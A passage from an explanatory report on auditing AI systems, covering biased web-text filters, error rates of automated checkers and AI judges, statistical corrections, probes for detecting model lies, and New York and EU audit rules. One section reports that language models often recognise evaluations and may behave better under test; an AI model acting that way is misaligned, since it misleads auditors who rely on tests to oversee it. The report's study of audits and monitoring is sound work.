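Text filters can have a similar effect. C4, a collection of 365 million English web documents, excludes every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words that was first used to filter a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used a classifier to estimate each page's dialect. It found that the word list had removed 42% of pages classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those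 classed as White-aligned. In a sample of removed pages, only 31% belonged to largely sexual topics. Others were about medicine, law or politics.

The classifier has since turned out to be unreliable. In *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of the dialect read pages from C4 that the classifier had labelled African American English. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages where the classifier was least confident and only 23% of those where it was most confident. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The 42% figure therefore partly reflects how the word list treats pages about hip-hop. The dialect was already scarce before the word list removed anything, at about 0.11% of documents, compared with 0.07% afterwards.

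Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity or quality on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the mainstream English of white Americans. But the researchers chose the texts with the same classifier, so the same doubt applies to this result.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) avoided the classifier by counting mentions of named people in web pages from 2024. The table shows the share of mentions that four of their seven filters removed. "Post-colonial" refers to people from formerly colonised countries and to minorities such as African Americans.

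| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The first two filters removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, partly because they removed pornography, as intended. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions they removed. The two quality filters removed more mentions of men than of women, and they were poor at removing offensive text. The Reddit-based filter removed 45% of all sentences but only 31% of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful, so the harmful share of the remaining text rose by about a quarter.

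A quality filter favours text that resembles its examples of good writing. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) calls this a value judgement about whose text belongs in the data. The study used articles from US high school newspapers to examine the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3. According to the summary in *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), the filter was more likely to rate text from wealthier, larger and urban schools as high quality. Developers can detect such effects by keeping the removed text long enough to compare it with what remains.

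### Three scores or one total

A buyer comparing ten products might prefer a single score that combines integrity, privacy and bias. With three separate scores there may be no clear winner, and the buyer will then weigh them informally, perhaps without noticing. If a combined score's weights are published, others can at least object to them.

The digit experiment shows the danger. Suppose the 8s represent a small group of people and the 2s a large one, and the bias score is the accuracy on 8s as a percentage of the accuracy on 2s. The integrity and privacy scores in the table are invented.

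| Score out of 100 | Ordinary training | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 99 | 99 |
| Privacy | 20 | 90 |
| Bias | 98 | 79 |
| Average | 72 | 89 |

The average rises by 17 points even though the model is now wrong about 23% of the small group, up from 3%. Changing the weights would not reliably reveal the problem, because the average would fall only if bias counted for more than 3.7 times as much as privacy. If the company had no data on group membership and left out the bias score, the private model's average would rise to 94.5, so the company would benefit from not checking for bias.

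An average within the bias check can hide the same failure. The 8s were 0.9% of the training images, so on a test set with the same mix, a 20-point fall in accuracy on 8s would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

The scores also lack a common unit. The mathematics of differential privacy does not determine whether an ε of 6.2 deserves 90 points or 30, or how many points of privacy make up for one point of bias. Bias alone may need several scores, because different measures can give different results. In experiments by Demelius and colleagues, differential privacy widened the gap in accuracy between men and women on the Adult data but not the gap in AUROC.

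A safer approach is to set a minimum for each property and use a total only to rank systems that meet all three minimums. The report should show the separate scores, the result for the worst-affected group and the number of people in it, and should mark anything unmeasured as unknown. All the scores need to come from the same version of the system. Otherwise, a developer could test for bias, add differential privacy, test for leakage, and then report passing both tests even though no single version had passed both.

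## How automated checkers fail, and how their errors are measured

A minimum score for each property offers no protection if the checker that produces it is often wrong. Two numbers describe a checker's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of real faults that it flags, and specificity is the share of sound items that it passes. If faults are rare, both numbers can be very high even when almost all of the checker's alarms are false.

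### Rare faults and false alarms

Suppose a company checks a million chatbot replies for leaked personal details, and 1 reply in 10,000 contains some. The checker has a sensitivity of 99%, so it flags 99 of the 100 leaks. Its specificity is also 99%, so it wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 clean replies, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are real.

The result depends on the base rate p, the share of items that have the fault:

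share of alarms that are real = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

| Base rate | Real alarms, with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

The checker is still useful, because reviewers would find 99% of the leaks by reading only the flagged replies, which are 1% of the total. The danger is that someone acts on the alarms without reviewing them, for example by suspending every account behind a flagged reply.

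Better sensitivity would hardly help, because a checker that caught all 100 leaks would still raise 9,999 false alarms. Raising specificity to 99.99% would cut the false alarms to about 100, so half of all alarms would be real. A second checker, run only on the flagged replies, could do nearly as well. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, it would keep 98 of the leaks and only 100 of the false alarms.

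Measuring such high accuracy takes a lot of labelled material. A checker would have to pass about 30,000 sound items without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that its specificity is at least 99.99%. Sensitivity is harder to measure because a random sample of 10,000 replies contains only about one leak. Auditors can plant known faults and measure the share the checker finds, but that rate applies to real faults only if the planted ones resemble them.

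### Correcting a measured rate

An auditor may want to know how common a fault is, without needing to find each case. A checker's raw count gives the wrong answer, but the auditor can correct it. If θ is the true rate, the checker flags

observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

of the items. Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

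Suppose an AI judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 3% of a chatbot's replies. The true rate of faulty replies is then (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01/0.88, or about 1.1%. Among 10,000 replies, about 114 are faulty, and the judge flags 102 of them. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,886, or about 198, so nearly two thirds of the 300 flagged replies are false positives.

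*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI judges a 1978 formula long used to correct the results of medical screening tests. People label a small set of items that the judge has also labelled, and comparing the two sets of labels gives estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. In a simulation, the judge recognised 90% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and 70% of incorrect ones (its specificity). Ordinary 95% confidence intervals around its raw scores almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

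The correction adds uncertainty, because errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity carry over into the result. If people label 1,000 random replies in the chatbot example, the corrected rate of 1.1% has a margin of error of about one percentage point either way. Simply counting the faults people found in those 1,000 replies, without using the judge, would give a margin of 0.7 points.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the judge is worth using. Let q be both its sensitivity and its specificity, and suppose it can label as many items as the auditor wants. The corrected estimate is then more precise than a plain count of the human labels only if the true rate lies within

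1/2 ± √(1/2 − 1/(4(2q − 1)²))

A judge with q below about 85% does not help at any true rate. A judge with q = 90% helps when the true rate is between 17% and 83%, and one with q = 99% helps when it is between 1% and 99%. Serious faults tend to be rare, so this version of the method is weakest in the cases where safety auditors would most want to use it.

Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot replies. None was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, was good enough.

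Sometimes an auditor only needs to know whether a fault rate is below an agreed limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) builds a judge's estimated error rates into a test for this, which keeps the chance of a false positive at a chosen level.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many machine labels with a few human ones in a different way. They take the average of the machine's labels on all the items, then subtract its average error on the items that people have also labelled:

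estimate = machine's rate on all items − (machine's rate − human rate) on the labelled items

Suppose the judge flags 3.0% of 100,000 replies. People then label another 1,000 random replies and find 12 faults, while the judge flags 31 of the same replies. In this sample the judge overcounts by 1.9 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the 100,000 replies is 3.0 − 1.9 = 1.1%. The method doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It also works for scores on a scale, medians and regression results.

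The original method can be less precise than human labels alone when the judge is poor. *PPI++* (2023), by Angelopoulos and co-authors, solves this by weighting the judge's labels according to how well they match the human ones. If the judge is useless, the weight falls towards zero, which leaves only the human labels.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that in large samples even the original version is more precise than the sensitivity and specificity correction. It also found that no method is more precise than the weighted version for yes-or-no labels. The table uses the paper's formulas to compare approximate margins of error for two cases, each with 1,000 random human labels and 100,000 machine labels.

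| Method | Fault in 1.1% of replies, judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity | Fault in 30% of replies, judge with 95% for both |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±0.66 points | ±2.84 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | ±1.01 | ±1.53 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.90 | ±1.41 |
| Weighted version (PPI++) | ±0.55 | ±1.35 |

The weighted method makes 1,000 human labels as informative as about 1,400 in the first case and about 4,400 in the second. The difference fits a limit that Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If a judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no correction can save more than half of the human labels. The limit applies in the first case, where the chatbot is right 98.9% of the time and the judge 97.9%, but not in the second, where the chatbot is right 70% of the time and the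 judge 95%. Dorner and colleagues found smaller savings in practice than the limit allows. The limit is most restrictive for the newest and strongest models, because no better model exists to judge them.

Besides precision, an auditor who monitors a system for months may want to be able to reuse old human labels. Suppose 30% of replies were faulty in January, when people labelled a sample, and 10% are faulty in February. A judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity flags 14% of the February replies. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the judge's January overcount of 2 points and gives 12%. The older formula gives the correct rate, (0.14 + 0.95 − 1)/0.90 = 10%, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for this reason. The formula assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which they may not if a new version of the chatbot makes subtler mistakes.

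All of these methods treat the human labels as the truth. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the estimated sensitivity then measures agreement with the human annotator instead of accuracy. If reviewers catch every faulty reply but also mark 1% of the sound ones as faulty, a true fault rate of 1.1% becomes 2.1% in their labels, and every method corrects its estimate toward 2.1%. Wrong labels can also make a checker's correct finding look like an error, as may have happened with the agent's unsupported finding in the Slovak web corpus. An auditor who knows the reviewers' error rates can correct for them, but only if the reviewers and the automated judge tend to make unrelated mistakes.

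### What sways an AI judge

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most AI judges favoured whichever of two answers came first. They also tended to prefer longer answers, even when the extra words added nothing.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested whether judges still have such faults. They gave 15 judges pairs of answers in which one answer was known to be better, then changed something that should not matter, such as the order of the answers. A judge's verdict sometimes changes even when the same pair is repeated, so the researchers counted only the extra changes. Swapping the answers changed 37 and 21 verdicts per 100 for two language models from 2024, but at most 6 for five models from 2026. Older warnings about order therefore exaggerate the problem for current language models.

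Typed decision models are a newer kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. The typical language model in the study cost 37 times as much per verdict. All eight decision models were also sensitive to order, and the worst changed 24% of its verdicts when the order changed. Auditors can remove the effect by asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities, which doubles the cost.

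Tone affected both kinds of judge. The accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42% when the better answer had an emotional tone, such as sad or angry. Some of that fall may be reasonable, because rewriting the answers in that tone may also have made them less clear.

A decision model can seem robust to fake citations if testers add them only to the worse answer. In that test, the typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% because it distrusted the citation. When the citation was added to the better answer instead, accuracy fell to 41%.

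Judges also often make the same errors. Lukassen and colleagues estimated how easily each pair of answers could mislead decision models and the 2026 language models, and the estimates for the two groups had a correlation of 0.95. They cite another study, which found that language models gave the same wrong answer for about 96% of one decision model's most confident errors. A second checker is much less useful when it repeats the first one's errors. If it repeated 96% of the false alarms in the leak example, about 9,600 would remain instead of 100.

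### Judges that prefer their own answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight language models answer 620 clinical questions from US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, without seeing which model had written them. A model might rank its own answer first because it really is the best, so the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

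All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting wins alone would have been a misleading measure of this bias. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, but the other judges also ranked them highly, and its bias was a moderate 0.97 places. Qwen 3.8 27B placed its own answers above only 18.8% of its rivals', but the other judges placed them even lower.

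The models showed bias even when the answers were unnamed. Revealing the names reduced the average bias slightly, by 0.09 places, and removing the scoring criteria left it at about the same level. Ansari and colleagues think that judges may be responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning, and recommend panels of judges from several model families. Such panels may not be enough, because *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that judges also favour models that behave like themselves. Doctors had not finished reviewing the medical answers, so the study cannot show which judges came closest to expert opinion.

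In the same study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. Subtracting the effect of length can make a judge less accurate, because longer answers are sometimes better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested this correction on machine-written summaries in which the longer ones had received higher human scores. The judge's success at picking out the best summaries fell from 0.52 to 0.43. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) warns that a corrected judge can also declare a tie between answers that differ in quality. An auditor therefore needs human labels to check whether a correction has made the judge better or worse.

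### A bias gap that the judge creates

An AI judge's errors do the most harm in a bias check when they are more common for one group than another. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot insults speakers of one dialect more often than speakers of another. The chatbot actually insults 1% of each group. The judge detects 90% of the insults, but it wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations in dialect A and 4% in dialect B.

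| Per 10,000 conversations | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| Real insults | 100 | 100 |
| Insults that the judge flags | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless conversations that it flags | 198 | 396 |
| Measured rate | 2.9% | 4.9% |

The judge has created a gap of two percentage points where none exists. A significance test would not reveal the mistake, because the gap is about seven times its standard error, and collecting more conversations would only make the false result look more certain.

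Correcting both groups with one average specificity widens the false gap between them. At 97%, the formula gives 2.1% for dialect B and slightly less than zero for dialect A. With each group's own specificity, it gives 1.0% for both. The same judge could also hide a real gap. If the chatbot insulted 3% of dialect A speakers and 1% of dialect B speakers, the measured rates would be 4.6% for A and 4.9% for B.

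*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that results can be biased when a judge's accuracy varies across items. Auditors therefore need human labels from every group they compare. An auditor would need about 1,100 harmless conversations in each dialect to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between false-positive rates of 2% and 4%. Auditing many subgroups would multiply that work, and running so many tests would also produce more false alarms.

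Real judges may well have such differences. In OpenAI's study of replies to users with different names, the AI judge agreed with human raters less often about race than about gender. A test by Lukassen and colleagues was more reassuring. Notes saying that the assistant behind an answer was, for example, Black, female or a refugee changed no more verdicts than a note calling it a software engineer. But the researchers caution that identity usually shows through names, dialect or subject matter, so their test does not establish that the judges treat groups fairly.

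### How much access, data and compute an auditor needs

In the three simulated audits from the section on manual review, Goyal and colleagues varied the auditor's level of access to the model, amount of data (queries or transcripts) and compute (the size of the probe, the neural network that did the checking). They ran each combination 64 times to see how much the results varied by chance.

The fairness audit used 1,650 small classifiers trained on synthetic data. Training penalised a gap between two groups in some classifiers and rewarded it in others, so the true gaps varied widely. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries with a classifier's answers and estimated the gap from them. Extra queries and a larger probe mattered more than access, and a larger probe alone reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10.

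Extra queries help because they reduce sampling error. If a classifier returns yes about half the time, the difference between two groups' yes rates has a standard error of about 0.5 with four queries and 0.1 with 100. Compute mattered partly because of the set-up. With 100 queries, the probe received 5,450 numbers, and the smaller probes could have only one or two neurons in each layer. An auditor who just compared the two averages would need almost no computing power.

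The second audit, also of small classifiers, tested whether the probe could spot falsified answers, which actually belonged to other inputs. It measured success by AUROC, the share of pairs of one falsified and one honest answer in which the falsified answer gets the higher suspicion score. For example, if the probe gives two falsified answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest ones 0.6 and 0.2, the falsified answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 3/4 = 0.75.

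A probe given only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50, no better than guessing, because an honest "yes" looks the same as a dishonest one. The probe could detect the falsification only if it had learned how that particular model ought to answer, which amounts to learning the model itself.

Giving the probe the raw score as well raised its AUROC by 0.08 on average, and adding the internal layer closest to the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer closest to the input added 0.05, probably because it retains information about the input that later layers lose. Even with all these gains, the average AUROC was only about 0.69, so an auditor with access to every layer would still often be wrong. Using more than about 100 queries per model made little difference.

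The third audit used probes to detect lies by four large language models. Access to one internal layer raised AUROC by an average of 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. A probe that saw only the text scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, so a rule about access to a model's internals that suits one model may not suit another.

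The probes were trained on models instructed to lie, and they transferred poorly to other lies. In one test, models gave one answer in neutral conditions and a different one under pressure. The probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. More training data usually made the transfer slightly worse, perhaps because the probes became more specialised. A checker trained on known faults may fail in the same way on new kinds of fault.

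AUROC also doesn't reflect the base rate, which here is the share of replies that are lies. The lie detector scored an AUROC of 0.98 on familiar lies using one internal layer and 3,000 transcripts. If its scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of honest replies would catch about 72% of lies. If one reply in 1,000 were a lie, 100,000 replies would produce about 72 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

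The first two audits are a poor guide to the exact resources a real audit would need. Each classifier took five numbers as input and had 865 adjustable weights, whereas a large language model has billions. The researchers also knew the right answer for every classifier and trained the probe on hundreds of them, which a real auditor could rarely do. Many of the published charts show only the best of the 64 runs. But a cleverer method might do better with the same resources. The difference between the two audits probably still holds for larger models, because the reasons for it do not depend on size.

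### Manipulated results and recognised tests

Audited companies have a reason to make their products look good. Vadlamani and colleagues mention two precedents from outside AI: a 1990s dispute over Sun Microsystems' results on the CaffeineMark benchmark, and Volkswagen's diesel cars, which met emissions limits in official tests but exceeded them on the road. Goyal and colleagues cite several studies showing that an audited party can also manipulate the evidence in an AI audit.

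A model may distort its own test results without anyone at the company intending it. Goyal and colleagues cite 2025 research finding that large language models often detect when they are being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in use. Neither more test questions of the same kind nor the statistical corrections above will fix this, because the replies may show unusually good behaviour even if human reviewers label every one correctly.

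Auditors respond by checking the evidence as well as the system. They can use the product as ordinary customers do and compare its answers with those of the version the company supplied. They can also keep their test questions private and replace them regularly. Access to a model's internals helps, because many layers of activity would be harder to fake than a single answer. Goyal and colleagues add that the auditor then needs a probe that can detect inconsistencies across many samples.

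An audit report should include any signs that the model recognised it was being tested, because they make a good result weaker evidence. Vadlamani and colleagues also want auditors to keep monitoring systems after release. Road tests exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, and logs of real use can similarly reveal chatbot behaviour that tests miss. However, software has to pick out the relevant conversations, and Vadlamani and colleagues warn that this filtering introduces its own errors.

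If a model makes fewer mistakes in tests than in logs of real use, it may have recognised the test, or real users may ask harder questions. An auditor can distinguish between these explanations by replaying a random sample of real requests in the test environment, with the users' permission and their personal details removed. If the model makes fewer mistakes there on the same requests, something about the test environment has changed its behaviour.

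## What automated checks can and cannot assure

Even a checker with known error rates produces only a result. Turning that result into assurance takes several more steps, and software can perform only some of them.

### From a test result to assurance

Suppose a check on the hiring tool from the first section finds that the tool shortlists 30% of men and 27% of women, a ratio of 0.90. An employer can take assurance from that ratio only if six conditions are met.

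| Step | In the hiring example | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| A stated claim | The tool shortlists women and men for office jobs at similar rates | Draft the wording, though the vendor has to stand behind it |
| A valid metric | The ratio of the two shortlisting rates | Calculate it once people have chosen it |
| A threshold | At least 0.8, after allowing for sampling error | Compare the result with it |
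| Evidence about the deployed version | Decisions on real applicants, stored with the version number | Nearly all of the work |
| An independent reader | An auditor with no stake in the vendor | Summarise the evidence and point out gaps |
| Someone who must act on failure | A manager who has to suspend the tool | Raise the alarm, or switch the tool off if someone has authorised that |

Software is most useful in the middle of the table. It can record every decision, match it to a version of the model and recalculate the ratio each night at almost no cost, but it cannot hold the vendor accountable for the claim or require a manager to act.

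A failure at any step can undo the others. If the vendor tested version 3 and the employer runs version 4, the ratio of 0.90 was measured on a different product. If nobody has to respond to a poor result, the employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool.

### From a yearly report to continuous monitoring

Suppose a lender promises that approval rates for two groups will never differ by more than 5 percentage points. Each month it receives 2,000 applications from each group and approves about half. From January to September the gap is 2 points. In October the lender updates its model, and the gap rises to 10 points for the rest of the year.

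An auditor who pools the whole year finds an average gap of (9 × 2 + 3 × 10) / 12 = 4 points. With 24,000 applicants in each group, the 95% margin of error is about 0.9 points, so the upper end of the interval is below 5 and the lender passes. An auditor who checks monthly would find a gap of about 10 points in October, with a margin of error of 3.1 points, and would discover the broken promise within weeks.

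Monthly results are noisier, however. In a month with a measured gap of 3 points, the true gap could plausibly be as large as 6.1 points, so the lender could not show that it had kept its promise that month. Frequent checks also need the sequential tests described in the section on bias, or false alarms will accumulate.

Some automated checks need data that only become available much later. A lender knows its approval rates the same day but may wait years to learn who repays, so it can check for unequal approval rates between groups long before it can compare error rates.

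### Two proposals for monitoring

In a paper for KDD 2026, a data-mining conference, Vadlamani and colleagues propose that auditors estimate the risk that a deployed system is breaking a stated rule, and intervene when that risk gets too high. The developer would use the results to update the model, and the audit would succeed if the updated model kept the risk within its limit.

The paper reports no new experiment and relies on earlier methods, mostly for fairness, where regulators have already supplied rules such as the four-fifths rule. One of these methods, conformal fairness, builds on conformal prediction, in which a model returns a set of possible answers large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The software determines how large the sets should be using examples with known answers. An auditor can then test whether the sets are equally reliable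 for different groups.

Researchers have tested conformal fairness, but its guarantee holds only if new cases are interchangeable with the examples used to set it up. Changes in users and data after release can break that assumption, and those changes are why Vadlamani and colleagues want monitoring. They cite newer methods designed to adapt to change.

Extending the approach from fairness to safety is still a proposal. Vadlamani and colleagues acknowledge that much safety research relies on people recognising unsafe behaviour when they see it, which gives software no rule to monitor. They also find no good benchmarks for how people and AI systems work together.

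The Trustworthy AI Posture framework, by Lupo and colleagues, focuses on organising evidence. "Posture" is a computer security term for the current state of an organisation's defences. The framework breaks a legal duty into claims and connects each claim to a risk of failure, a control meant to prevent that failure and evidence that the control works. For example, a duty to protect customers' data might lead to the claim that a chatbot's logs contain no bank card numbers. The control would be a filter, and the evidence would be a nightly scan of the logs.

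Each test returns success or failure, and the software combines the results into a status for the claim, the system and the whole organisation. The framework keeps the list of duties separate from the tests, so a company could reuse the same test under several countries' laws.

Lupo and colleagues tried this by mapping the Australian government's AI guardrails to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. The mapping shows that the structure can fit a real product. This is evidence about the framework's design, as is its score on its authors' own benchmark. Only a trial in working organisations could show how many faults the framework finds.

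A combined status is also prone to false alarms. If a company runs 200 independent tests a night, each with a 1% chance of failing by mistake, and one failure turns the overall status red, the status will be wrongly red on 87% of nights, and staff will soon learn to ignore it.

### How New York City calculates its impact ratio

New York City's law on hiring software is a useful test of these ideas because employers have published results under it. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary on its website. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which works like the disparate impact ratio in the census example except that the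 reference group is always the category with the highest selection rate.

The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law does not cover age or disability, so an auditor does not have to check how a tool treats applicants over 60.

The city's rules include an invented example with 2,571 applicants in the combined categories. The table shows five of the 14 categories.

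| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Asian men | 321 | 167 | 52.0% | 0.997 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.876 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

Only the last ratio is below 0.8. It would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more Native American woman. The rules let an auditor omit the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these 17 women make up 0.7%. The summary must still give their number and selection rate and explain the omission.

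For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median. This can miss bias at the cut-off an employer uses. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio of women's rate to men's is 1.00. If the employer interviews the top 20, and they are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.33.

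Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In another of the city's examples, a tool rates applicants for "culture fit", and 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men. That ratio is also 0.33, although the two categories contain only 28 people. According to the city's official guidance, the law does not require an employer to act on such a result. Other laws against discrimination still apply, so a poor audit result could help a rejected applicant bring a case.

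### What 116 audits left out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use applicant tracking software, though not all such software falls under the law.

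In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios involved race or combinations of race and sex. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), found that 96% of ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single low ratio is enough to place it among the 53%.

The published ratios may be far from the true ones, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has a known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x people have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between

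s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

The city's example mentions 250 applicants whose sex or race is unknown. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84. Depending on how many of the 250 are Black and how many of those the tool selected, the ratio could be anything from 0.51 to 1.27. The extremes assume that all 250 are Black and that the tool rejected all of them (0.51) or selected all of them (1.27).

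Among the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this basis. The researchers recognise that the missing people are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that the missing people had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

The city does not let auditors infer missing race data from names and addresses. This avoids the labelling errors described in the earlier discussion of proxy race, but it excludes applicants whose race is unknown from the results.

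Some of the other faults would be easy for software to catch:

- 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate.
- 86% did not give the date when the employer first used the tool, which the law requires.
- Of the 25 reports from 2023, only 13 had a matching report for 2024.

Finding other faults takes a reader who understands the purpose of an audit. When an employer has too few real decisions, the auditor may use test data, and the city sets no standard for that data. One audit used random numbers in place of the tool's scores, so its ratios contained no information about the tool. In another, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

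Even real data may come from other employers. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers, and the published summaries often omit how much came from the employer that posted them. Different companies that used software from the vendor HireVue posted reports with identical results, probably because the reports shared an underlying analysis. An applicant who reads such a report learns little about how that employer uses the tool.

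### Who checks the employers

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies if the tool's output is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or is used to overrule a conclusion people have reached. An employer who gives the score the same weight as an interview can reasonably conclude that it needs no audit, so *Null Compliance* does not treat a missing audit as proof of a violation.

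The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called that enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and its inaccurate reviews of companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the department had missed, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Some of the employers may have a good explanation.

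The city's tracking of its own AI use has a similar weakness. A later state audit noted that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State, August 2026). An agency that fails to recognise a tool as AI would not report it.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for a year could therefore face a large total fine, but only if someone noticed the violations.

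Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send audits to a central public collection in a machine-readable format. A short program could then list every audit that was out of date or contained an impossible ratio. The program could not find employers that had wrongly decided they were exempt. An inspector would have to find them by asking how recruiters use the scores.

### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

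Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to document where its data came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, and what assumptions they made. The provider must also look for gaps and harmful biases in the data. The data has to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose.

The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. Ragnedda and Ruiu see the delay as a chance to improve the assessments while officials finish the standards.

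Software can check some of what Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires, for example by counting missing values and duplicates. But the Act gives no figure for "sufficiently representative", and people have to decide whom the data should represent. A dataset with the same age profile as the population may be unsuitable for a tool that assesses applicants for apprenticeships, because they tend to be younger.

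Most providers of hiring and credit systems will assess their own compliance, so the Act does not guarantee an independent review. It does require them to monitor their systems after sale and correct any that fail to comply. New York requires an independent audit but does not require anyone to act on the findings.

Data protection law adds a separate test for privacy. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, says in its Opinion 28/2024 that a trained model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about anyone in the training data, or of obtaining it through ordinary queries, is insignificant. The board tells authorities to examine how the developer selected the data and trained the model, and how well the model resisted attacks such as membership inference.

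Automated tests can disprove a company's claim that its model is anonymous if an attack reveals leakage, but they cannot prove the claim, because failed attacks do not rule leakage out. The authorities therefore also need evidence about how the model was trained, such as a proof of differential privacy.

### California regulates the auditors

California's governor signed two laws on AI audits on 9 September 2026. They deal with who may audit and how auditors should behave, but neither sets a test that an AI system must pass.

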